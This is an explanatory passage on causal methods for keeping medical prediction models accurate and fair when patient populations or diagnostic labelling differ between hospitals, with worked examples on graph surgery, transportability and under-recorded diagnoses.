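For the skin model, Schrouff and colleagues drew a simple diagram in which age and sex ($A$) affect both the condition ($Y$) and the photographs ($X$), and the condition also affects the photographs. They added an environment node $S$, which is 0 for the original population and 1 for the new one. This node works like the selection variable in a selection diagram, except that they used data from both populations to test where its arrows should go.

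For each variable $U$ with direct causes $\text{pa}(U)$, the test asks whether

$$P(U \mid \text{pa}(U), S=0) = P(U \mid \text{pa}(U), S=1)$$

It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two populations apart using only the direct causes of $U$.
2. Use the classifier's output to weight the records, so that these causes have the same distribution in both populations.
3. Compare the weighted averages of $U$. A significant difference means that $S$ needs an arrow to $U$.

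Suppose a condition affects 10% of young people and 30% of old people in two populations, but one population is 50% old and the other is 80% old. The overall rates are 20% and 26%. When both populations are weighted to be 50% old, both rates are 20%, so the test finds a change in age but none in the condition. A photograph has too many dimensions for this comparison, so the researchers replaced each photograph with the output of a model that predicts the condition.

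They also checked the method on shifts they created themselves. When they removed some younger acne patients from one copy of the American data, the tests correctly detected changes in age and in the frequency of acne, but none in the photographs.

All three mechanisms changed between the United States and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. Three of the 27 categories differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed among people with the same condition, age and sex. Twenty-five of the 27 categories differed in frequency between the United States and the skin cancer clinics. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift.

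The intensive care data had a compound shift too. The cardiac units had older patients and more men, and patients of the same age and sex had different other illnesses depending on the kind of unit. Treatments also differed. The tests found no significant change in how laboratory results or length of stay depended on their causes, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed. A classifier could use these causes to tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy, which leaves few comparable patients, and the researchers acknowledge that the test may have had too little power. The records given to the model also left out the reason for admission, which probably affects everything else.

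Another limitation, which matters more for fairness, is that the tests cannot separate two explanations for an arrow from $S$ to the label. It can mean that a disease is more common in one place, or that doctors there label it differently. For example, some of the labels from the skin cancer clinics came from biopsies, while the American ones came from clinicians' opinions. Separating the explanations requires knowing how each dataset was made.

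### Why the available remedies did not fit

Most remedies assume that only one mechanism has changed. Correcting for a new disease rate, as in the skin-cancer example, requires the disease to look the same in both places, which was not true in the photographs. Some methods adapt a model to each new site, but they need labelled patients from that site and produce a separate model for each.

Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive care model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups. In the general units, this reduced the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. But the adjustment compensated for a pattern of errors that the cardiac units did not share, so in those units the gap grew from 7 points to 11.4, and the violation of equalised odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

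More varied training data did not solve the problem either. The researchers added cases from the skin cancer clinics to the American training data, roughly doubling its size, and tested the new model in Colombia. Its overall accuracy there was closer to its accuracy on the training populations, but an 11.4-point gap between age groups remained. They recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can run these tests before choosing a remedy.

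They also considered a feature-selection method from *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It offers a guarantee for unseen populations, but in both applications it would have required rejecting every available input.

### Choosing inputs for accuracy and fairness

Singh and colleagues start from a causal diagram with arrows that show what may change. They look for a set of inputs $F$ that meets two conditions:

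- **For accuracy:** $Y$ is independent of $S$ given $F$. This is the test for a stable predictor.
- **For fairness:** $F$ is independent of $S$ given $A$ if the goal is demographic parity, or given $Y$ and $A$ if the goal is equalised odds.

The first condition alone does not ensure fairness. It keeps the risk for each input the same, but the mix of inputs within a group may still change, which can change the share of the group that the model classes as positive. The second condition prevents this. If both hold, a model that satisfies the fairness constraint in the training population also satisfies it in the target. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the researchers prove that their method has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier across all target populations that meet both conditions.

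One of their examples is a flu model that uses age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinics differ in the ages of their patients and in how well they measure temperature. Age and exposure meet both conditions, but temperature doesn't. In a simulation with large differences between clinics, leaving out temperature kept accuracy high but made the predictions less fair. Adding an equalised-odds constraint made them fair again with little loss of accuracy.

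Singh and colleagues then applied the method to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They used 24,852 hospital stays from the same Boston database as the intensive care model, 21% of which involved the condition. There was no second hospital. They split the stays at random into a training and a target population, then made two changes:

- They removed half of the women from the training data, which lowered the share of women from 40% to 25%.
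- They deleted the result of one blood test, blood urea nitrogen, for half of the target patients, as if doctors there ordered it less often.

The method keeps every input except that blood test. The table gives results for the target population. The middle column shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing would score 0.21. The last column shows the largest violation of equalised odds between men and women.

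| Model | Predictive performance | Fairness violation |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.626 | 0.040 |
| Without the blood test | 0.651 | 0.037 |
| All inputs, with fairness constraint | 0.620 | 0.019 |
| Without the blood test, with fairness constraint | 0.645 | 0.019 |

Leaving out the blood test improved the predictions, and the constraint halved the unfairness. But the constraint worked just as well when the model used all the inputs, so the experiment does not show that choosing inputs causally was necessary for fairness to carry over. This may be because the researchers deleted test results without regard to sex.

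The gain in accuracy can also be explained simply by how the researchers handled missing results. They replaced them with the average, so the model made predictions for untested patients as if their results were ordinary. They acknowledge that their experiment mixes the effect of changing populations with the effect of handling missing data badly, and they planned to repeat it across several hospitals.

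The guarantee also depends on which mechanisms change. The method can handle a different mix of groups, or a different way of measuring something that does not cause the disease. It can't handle a direct arrow from $S$ to the label, so it doesn't help if doctors in the training population under-diagnosed one group. It also generally can't handle changes in the other causes of the disease. In these cases it returns no model rather than one with a false guarantee.

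### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria call the removal of unstable inputs graph pruning. Their lung cancer example shows how much it can waste. With unrecorded smoking ($K$), lung cancer ($Y$), aspirin ($D$) and chest pain ($C$), the diagram is:

$$S \rightarrow D \leftarrow K \rightarrow Y \rightarrow C \leftarrow D$$

Neither aspirin nor chest pain is a stable input here, so pruning removes both and predicts the same risk for everybody.

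Their alternative, graph surgery, removes the unstable mechanism and keeps the inputs. It predicts from an interventional distribution, as if somebody had assigned each patient the aspirin status they already have. The calculation starts with the joint distribution:

$$P(k)\,P(y \mid k)\,P(d \mid k)\,P(c \mid y, d)$$

Only the third factor depends on the hospital's policy. Deleting it and summing over smoking leaves $P(y)\,P(c \mid y, d)$, and rescaling gives the prediction:

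$$P(y \mid c, do(d)) = \frac{P(y)\,P(c \mid y, d)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,P(c \mid y', d)}$$

Every term on the right can be estimated from the records, even though they don't include smoking.

With the earlier figures, half the patients smoke, 5.5% have lung cancer (10% of smokers and 1% of others), and the training hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of others. Suppose also that chest pain affects 80% of cancer patients who do not take aspirin and 60% of those who do. Among people without cancer, the figures are 20% and 5%. The methods then give these risks to patients with chest pain:

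| Method | Takes aspirin | Does not take aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55% | 7% |
| Graph pruning | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Graph surgery | 41% | 19% |

ERM is exactly right at the training hospital, where taking aspirin is a sign of smoking, while surgery is exactly right at a hospital where doctors prescribe aspirin without regard to smoking. Surgery does not treat aspirin as evidence of smoking, but it still uses the fact that chest pain is more worrying in someone who takes a drug that relieves it.

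Subbaswamy and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a stable predictor in any causal diagram, if one exists. Some interventional distributions cannot be computed from the records, so the algorithm tries different sets of inputs and keeps the predictor that does best on held-out training data. Surgery can find every stable predictor that pruning can.

Surgery works even when $S$ points at the disease, where pruning always fails. But it then has to delete $P(y)$ as well, leaving only $P(c \mid y, d)$. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this amounts to assuming that half of all patients are ill. Under that assumption, a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin would get a predicted risk of 92%, so the hospital would still have to adjust it to its own disease rate.

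### The price of stability

A stable predictor leaves out information that may still be useful at the next hospital. This table shows the expected squared loss (lower is better) of the three lung cancer models over all patients, with and without chest pain, under three prescribing policies.

| Smokers / others who get aspirin | ERM | Pruning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10%, as in training | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
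| 50% / 50% | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.046 |

If the two percentages always add up to 100, ERM is the best of the three when the new hospital gives aspirin to more than about 70% of smokers. Below that, surgery is better. Surgery's loss also changes with the policy. Its predictions are "stable" in that they do not depend on the training hospital's policy, but their accuracy can still vary between hospitals.

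Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated data from this diagram, with continuous variables. Ordinary regression was more accurate when the prescribing policy was close to those in the training data, but its error grew quickly as the policy moved away from them, while the surgery estimator's error stayed low. They also tested a pruning method that selects stable inputs by comparing ten training environments, without using the diagram. It should have rejected both inputs, but it kept both in 70% of 500 repetitions.

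In their test on real data, models trained on three seasons of a year predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather in the fourth. Surgery had the lowest error of the four methods in three of the eight tests. It beat ordinary regression in four, but its average error over all eight was slightly higher than regression's (34.7 against 33.9). Nobody knows the true causal diagram for bicycle rentals, so the researchers had to guess it, as a hospital would.

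Singh and colleagues' flu simulation had a similar result. When the clinics differed only a little, their method was still fair but less accurate than it could have been, because it guarded against larger changes than occurred.

### Causal inputs against all inputs

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, made a much larger comparison on real data, using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several populations. For each task, they selected the inputs that causally influence the outcome, then compared models that used only those inputs against models that used all the available inputs.

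The models with all the inputs were more accurate in every task, both on the population they were trained on and on the new one. Nastl and Hardt found that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new population. Training methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the causal inputs. Algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or selected inputs that worked no better. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which inputs were causal.

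This is strong evidence against using only causal inputs by default, but it doesn't contradict the theory. The theory covers changes of any size, and real populations may seldom differ enough for unstable information to do more harm than good. In the lung cancer example, the aspirin policy would have to change a great deal. Smoking is the only cause of cancer in that diagram and isn't in the records, so a model restricted to recorded causes would give everyone a risk of 5.5%, as pruning does. ERM has a lower loss than this model unless the new hospital gives aspirin to fewer than about 19% of smokers and more than 81% of others.

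Causal inputs can also be unstable, because the risk given the recorded causes can change if the hospitals differ in an unrecorded cause of the disease or in how doctors diagnose it. A causal model also leaves out symptoms, since they are effects of the disease, even if the disease produces them in the same way everywhere. This could remove most of the useful evidence from a diagnostic model.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) makes a related argument about prediction from tables of data in general. It claims that finding the exact Markov boundary, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others irrelevant, is the wrong goal for predicting well, even though in theory a model needs only those inputs.

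Nastl and Hardt compared accuracy on the labels recorded in each new population. If two hospitals both under-diagnose the same group, a model can move from one to the other without losing accuracy on those labels and still be wrong about that group's disease. The racial bias of the care-management software reappeared in this way in the manufacturer's much larger dataset.

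## One dataset, two opposite verdicts, and the information that decides between them

A small example shows why a hospital cannot tell from its records alone whether its doctors have missed half of one group's illness. Suppose an image either shows a certain finding or doesn't. Group 0 and Group 1 each contain 1,000 people, 500 of them with the finding, and the labels for Group 0 are known to be correct. With or without the finding, members of Group 1 are half as likely as members of Group 0 to have a positive label. Two causal models could have produced these invented records:

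- **F:** The labels for Group 1 are also correct, and its members really have half the risk.
- **U:** People with the same image have the same risk in both groups, but doctors recorded only half of the illness in Group 1, whatever the image looked like.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 under F | Group 1 under U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels, with the finding | 300 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
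| Positive labels, without it | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Risk learned by ERM, with / without | 60% / 20% | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |
| True risk, with / without | 60% / 20% | 30% / 10% | 60% / 20% |

F and U give the same probability to every combination of finding, group and label, so ERM learns the same risks from both. These risks are right under F, but under U they are half the true risk for Group 1. If the hospital refers patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, it refers nobody from Group 1. That is correct under F, but under U it leaves out 500 people with the finding, 300 of whom are ill.

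Fairness metrics have the same problem. A classifier that marks everyone with the finding as ill raises 200 false alarms in Group 0 and 350 in Group 1, if we judge by the labels. That difference is real under F, but under U, 150 of the 350 people counted as false alarms in Group 1 are ill, and the classifier makes the same mistakes in both groups.

### The "no fair lunch" argument

Jones and colleagues argue that, for any training dataset, it is possible to construct two causal models that fit the data equally well, one of which makes a given model or metric appropriate and the other inappropriate. They call this "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems in optimisation.

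For missed diagnoses the construction takes one line. Choose any recording rate $r$ between the highest label rate in the group and 1, and suppose that the true risk is $P(Y=1 \mid x, a)/r$. If doctors record a share $r$ of the ill people at every image value, then

$$r \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x,a)}{r} = P(Y=1 \mid x,a)$$

and the labels come out as observed. F is the case $r = 1$ and U is the case $r = 0.5$.

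The medical examples in the 2023 paper come in pairs for this reason. Each pair has one fair and one unfair disparity of the same kind, such as age in Alzheimer's disease and access to dermatologists in skin cancer. Jones and colleagues say that the two causal structures cannot be distinguished using observational data.

They relate the argument to what Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call the fundamental problem of causal fairness analysis, which concerns the properties that a fairness measure computed from data should have. In the example, 40% of people in Group 0 and 20% in Group 1 have a positive label. A measure of unfair under-recording should be zero under F and 20 percentage points under U, but anything computed from the records alone has the same value in both cases. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore set out the assumptions that different causal criteria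 need, and offer a simplified standard diagram for stating them.

Jones and colleagues think the problem may be manageable in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear. Medical imaging has too many kinds of scanner, patient population and diagnostic process to meet those conditions.

The hospital has to find out which mechanism produced the labels and also decide which pathways are fair, an ethical question that evidence about the mechanism does not settle. Even if new diagnoses confirmed F, Group 0's higher risk might come from an injustice, like the pollution in the asthma example, and the hospital would have to decide whether to keep that difference in its target population.

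### Relabelled samples and unlabelled images

A few new diagnoses can distinguish F from U. Of the 350 people in Group 1 who have the finding and a negative label, none is ill under F and 150 (43%) are ill under U. If the hospital re-examines ten of them at random, the chance that none is ill is only 0.4% under U.

Estimating the recording rate takes more work, because it could be anything between the two extremes. If the hospital re-examines 100 of the 350 and finds 43 ill, the estimated risk for people in Group 1 with the finding is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%. The hospital should also re-examine people without the finding, in case doctors record illness at different rates for different images. All of this assumes that the new diagnoses are correct.

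Unlabelled images from the target population don't, by themselves, help us choose between U and F. Under U, the target population differs from the training population only in how doctors record disease, so its images look the same as the training images. They also look the same under F, so collecting more of them would still leave both models fitting the data.

With one further assumption, though, the images already in the records are enough. In Group 0, the finding appears in 75% of the ill and 33% of the healthy. If ill people look alike in both groups, and so do healthy people, the disease rate $\pi$ in Group 1 satisfies

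$$0.5 = 0.75\,\pi + 0.333\,(1-\pi)$$

because half of the group has the finding. The solution is 40%. Only 20% have a positive label, so doctors recorded half of the illness, as in U.

F is still possible if the assumption is wrong. Under F, 44% of the healthy people in Group 1 have the finding, perhaps because a harmless condition that leaves the same mark is more common there. The hospital could check this by imaging people from both groups who are known to be healthy.

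### Several training populations

Data from other hospitals may not show whether the labels are accurate. If a second hospital has more positive labels for Group 1, a test for shifts cannot show whether its doctors record more of the illness or Group 1 really has more of it there, as with the skin-disease data. If the second hospital also has rates of 30% and 10%, the prediction is stable, but both hospitals could be missing half of the cases.

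Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, work out what we can conclude from such stability. A representation $\phi(X)$ is any summary of the inputs, such as the numbers a neural network computes internally. It is transportable if $P^*(Y=1 \mid \phi(X))$ has the same value in every set of structural causal models that fits the selection diagrams and the data from the training populations.

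A representation can fail this test even when $P(Y \mid X)$ is identical everywhere. Suppose a nodule alone means a 50% risk and a shadow alone means a 10% risk in every population, and a model uses only the number of abnormalities. The risk for people with one abnormality could then be anywhere between 10% and 50% in the target population, depending on what share of them have a nodule. A representation that distinguishes nodules from shadows avoids this problem.

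When the diagrams are available, the method identifies which inputs the representation determines exactly and which it only restricts. It adds the restriction to the selection diagram as a new variable, and an existing algorithm then decides whether the conditional probability is transportable. In a simulation with two training populations, ERM did only slightly better than guessing in the target population. The best representation with the same conditional probability in both training populations did better, and the transport formula did best. The formula used some inputs that did not cause the label, because the diagrams showed how to correct for changes in them.

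Without the diagrams, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim need two assumptions:

- **Causal mechanistic stability:** All the populations share one causal diagram, and any mechanism that is the same in every training population is also the same in the target.
- **r-faithfulness:** If $P(Y=1 \mid \phi(X))$ is the same in two training populations, this reflects the structure of the selection diagram and is not a coincidence.

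Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that under these assumptions a representation is transportable exactly when $P(Y=1 \mid \phi(X))$ is the same in all the training populations. This result is useful because researchers can test the condition with data. But the stability assumption treats every training population as a possible target. They consider this reasonable for photographs of one room in spring, summer and autumn, but doubtful for using economic data from the United States and China to make predictions about India.

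The assumption is false for the hospital under U. If every training hospital misses half of Group 1's illness, the recording mechanism is stable across all of them, but it differs in the hospital's target population. The matching figures of 30% are good evidence about the labels at the next hospital of the same kind, but not about the disease.

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, study cases where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its signs on a scan. In their set-up, a hidden variable affects both the label and another cause of the inputs, and only the distribution of the hidden variable differs between populations. For example, a patient's department might affect both how likely they are to be ill and which scanner they get, and hospitals might differ in the share of patients in each department.

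The method learns a function $g$ meant to use only the part of the image that the scanner does not affect, and a function $h$ meant to use the rest. In population $e$ it predicts (before converting to probabilities)

$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X)$$

The first term stays fixed. The linear map $M^e$ is small enough to refit in a new population with a few labelled examples, so the model can still use any association between scanner and disease there. Training uses several populations and pushes $g(X)$ and $h(X)$ towards independence among people with the same label, as the causal diagram requires. It does not need records of which scanner was used.

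Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that this independence is necessary but not sufficient, so the method may not separate the two parts correctly. They also assume that neither part of the image affects the other. Their set-up does not suit U in any case, because it treats the label as the cause of the image and keeps all the mechanisms fixed, including the one that produces labels.

### Knowing how the hospital collected its data

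The hospital may already have the information it needs in records outside the dataset. If untested patients count as negative and the logs show that everyone had an accurate test, F is correct. If the logs instead show that clinicians tested everyone in Group 0 and a random half of Group 1, U is correct. Jones and colleagues ask publishers of medical datasets to describe how they collected and curated the data, because nobody can make informed assumptions about bias without that information.

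More often the hospital knows only roughly how much it misses. If its recording rate for Group 1 lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and healthy people never get a positive label, the true risk satisfies

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{r_{\max}} \;\le\; P^*(Y=1 \mid x) \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{r_{\min}}\right\}$$

| Assumed recording rate | Risk with the finding | Risk without it |
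|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 10% |
| 70% to 100% | 30% to 43% | 10% to 14% |
| 50% to 100% | 30% to 60% | 10% to 20% |
| 30% to 100% | 30% to 100% | 10% to 33% |

The last row covers every recording rate possible if the rate does not depend on the image. Even there, people without the finding stay below a 50% threshold, so the hospital knows what to do for half of Group 1. For the other half, it only needs to find out whether the recording rate is above or below 60%, which may be much easier than estimating the rate precisely.

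### Partial transportability

Partial transportability generalises this calculation. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) describes how to find the highest value that a target quantity, such as a classifier's error rate, could have in any set of causal models that fits the source data and the selection diagram. This bound is tight, so lowering it would require further information. More data from the same source populations would not remove the uncertainty.

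There are infinitely many causal models to consider, but a finite description is enough when the variables have finitely many values. Suppose a yes-or-no input $X$ affects a yes-or-no label $Y$. For any one person, $Y$ responds to $X$ in one of four ways: always yes, always no, the same as $X$, or the opposite of $X$. A causal model then amounts to a probability for each combination of response type and value of $X$. The method searches for the probabilities that maximise the classifier's error in the target, subject to two constraints. Each source model must reproduce its data, and populations that share a mechanism must have the same response types for it. For larger problems, the researchers replace the list of response types with neural networks.

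One of their simulated examples shows why a bound on the target error is worth having. The label depends on ten causes and some noise. A further variable reveals the noise almost perfectly in both source populations, but hardly at all in the target. Another variable is an effect of the label, and its mechanism stays the same. The error rates of three classifiers were:

| Inputs | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
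|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and the variable that reveals the noise | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Someone who chose by source error would pick the classifier that is no better than guessing in the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a procedure that searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error.

The hospital can compare worst cases in the same way. Suppose it assumes a recording rate between 50% and 100% and considers two rules for Group 1:

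| Rule for Group 1 | Error if all illness is on record | Error if half is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nobody as ill (ERM's rule) | 20% | 40% |
| Mark everyone with the finding as ill | 40% | 30% |

Both rules have a worst-case error of 40%, so they tie on that criterion. If missing an ill person is twice as bad as a false alarm, the worst case per 1,000 people is equivalent to 800 false alarms for ERM's rule and 450 for the other. The choice then depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, which the hospital can at least state openly.

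A selection diagram shows which mechanisms may differ but not by how much. With an arrow from $S$ to the label and no other information, the risk with the finding could be as high as 100%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the 50% limit on missed diagnoses. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* adds such limits to the theory for the effects of interventions. The user states how far a mechanism might shift, and the method returns an interval that holds for every target within that limit, even without any data from the target. In its experiments, the intervals contained the true effect when the stated limit was large enough to include the actual shift, but there is no such guarantee if the limit is too small.

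### Bounds on fairness when people are missing

In *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, Zhu, Galhotra and colleagues (2022) apply similar reasoning to selection. They start from a biased dataset, a diagram of what affects inclusion in it, and any outside statistics about the target population. They then calculate the smallest and largest values a fairness metric could take across all larger datasets that contain the biased one and agree with this information.

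Suppose a model marks 40% of Group 0 as high-risk wherever they live. In Group 1, it marks 60% of people who live near the clinic and 20% of those who live far away. Inclusion in the records depends only on where people live, and 90% of the recorded members of Group 1 live nearby. In the records, the model therefore marks 56% of Group 1, 16 points more than in Group 0. In the full population, the figure for Group 1 could be from 20% to 60%, so the gap could be up to 20 points in either direction. If a census shows that only a quarter of Group 1 live near the clinic, the figure is 30%, which is 10 points lower than in Group 0.

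The range also shrinks to a single value without a census if the inputs are independent of the inclusion variable $I$, given group membership and any attributes the metric conditions on. The metric then has the same value in the records and the target population. In other cases, developers can add the upper bound to the training objective as a penalty. If they get the bound close to zero, the model is approximately fair in every population consistent with what they know, provided the diagram is right.

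Zhu and colleagues report that models trained this way with limited outside statistics outperformed models from existing methods that had full information about the target. But the guarantee covers only the fairness metric, and a model that marks nobody as high-risk also has a gap of zero. The method also does not correct wrong labels for the people in the records.

### Working without a complete diagram

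Several recent papers try to reduce how much of the causal diagram researchers must supply. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, train on several environments and use the data to choose among three causal structures, each of which requires a different kind of independence. For example, if the label causes the inputs, the representation should be independent of the environment among people with the same label. The method favours the structure whose independence requirement a useful representation comes closest to meeting.

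On simulated data, the method identified the right structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 examples. On real pictures (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), the chosen structure changed with the style held out for testing, and statistical tests rejected all three requirements every time, so Behnam and Wang describe the choice as the closest structure, not the true one. Accuracy on unseen styles averaged 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ERM, but they set the penalty strength using accuracy on the test environment, which a hospital without target labels couldn't do. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot distinguish F from U.

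*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a small labelled sample from the target instead. In one example, the label equals $X_1 - X_2$ plus noise in the source and $X_3 - X_2$ plus noise in the target (keeping only the last digit). No set of inputs predicts the label the same way in both populations. But if researchers know which inputs matter in each population, a model can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to $X_3$ and $X_2$ without any target labels.

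If they don't know, the algorithm builds many candidate predictors from mechanisms learned in the source and keeps the one that does best on the target sample. With $n$ labelled target examples and a target process of $T$ steps, the extra error from not knowing the structure is at most of order $\sqrt{T^3 \log T / n}$. The number of examples needed to keep this error small therefore grows a little faster than $T^3$. If no source mechanism matches the target, the source data don't help. The theory assumes no hidden common causes.

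The hospital's problem is of this kind, with only two candidate models. The hospital uses the relabelled sample to choose between the ERM model as it stands and the same model with the risks for Group 1 doubled.

For treatment effects, Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine a trial in one population with ordinary records from another. They look for a set of patient characteristics $W$ for which

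$$P(y \mid do(x), w) = P^*(y \mid x, w)$$

In the example of Los Angeles and New York, $W$ might be age. The equation would then mean that New Yorkers who chose the treatment recover as often as trial participants of the same age who received it, and likewise for people without the treatment. Such a match is evidence that age accounts both for the difference between the cities and for who chooses treatment in New York. The match could also arise if two biases cancelled exactly, but Lelova and colleagues assume this does not happen. When the method finds no suitable set, it returns no estimate, even though someone with the right diagram could sometimes have transported the trial result.

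*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* considers an agent that learns by repeatedly choosing interventions, such as treatments. When the data cannot distinguish between several causal diagrams, its algorithm keeps the interventions that could be best under at least one of those diagrams. Separately, the paper assumes a known diagram and uses partial transportability to bound how well each intervention would work in a new population, so the agent can skip those that cannot be best.

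### Three steps, and what they leave to judgement

Jones and colleagues end their 2023 paper with a procedure for researchers who are about to train or audit a model:

1. **Identify the bias.** Ask whether the disease is more common in some groups, whether it looks different, and whether similar people get different labels.
2. **Judge each pathway.** Ask whether the disparity will persist in deployment, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use the sensitive information.
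3. **Choose the method and metrics.** For fair pathways, ERM is probably appropriate, with bias-preserving metrics and perhaps group membership as an extra input. For unfair ones, the options include better data, rebalancing and consistent relabelling, together with bias-transforming metrics and a check of performance in each group.

The hospital could not complete the first step with its records alone, because they don't show whether similar people get different labels, which is what separates U from F. It would also need a relabelled sample or its testing logs. The second step is difficult because its three questions can have different answers. For example, a disparity may persist in deployment even though no biological mechanism explains it, and the procedure has no rule for weighing one answer against another. Jones and colleagues reply that every method makes such assumptions, so researchers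 should state them and involve people from other disciplines.

The third step is harder when several pathways operate at once. In 2023 Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could handle fair and unfair disparities together. F and U are extreme cases, and the truth may well lie between them. Suppose the relabelled sample shows that doctors recorded 75% of the illness in Group 1. Dividing the 30% risk that ERM learned by this recording rate corrects for the missed diagnoses and gives a true risk of 40% for Group 1 members with the finding, compared with 60% in Group 0. The hospital still has to decide whether the remaining 20-point difference belongs in its target population.
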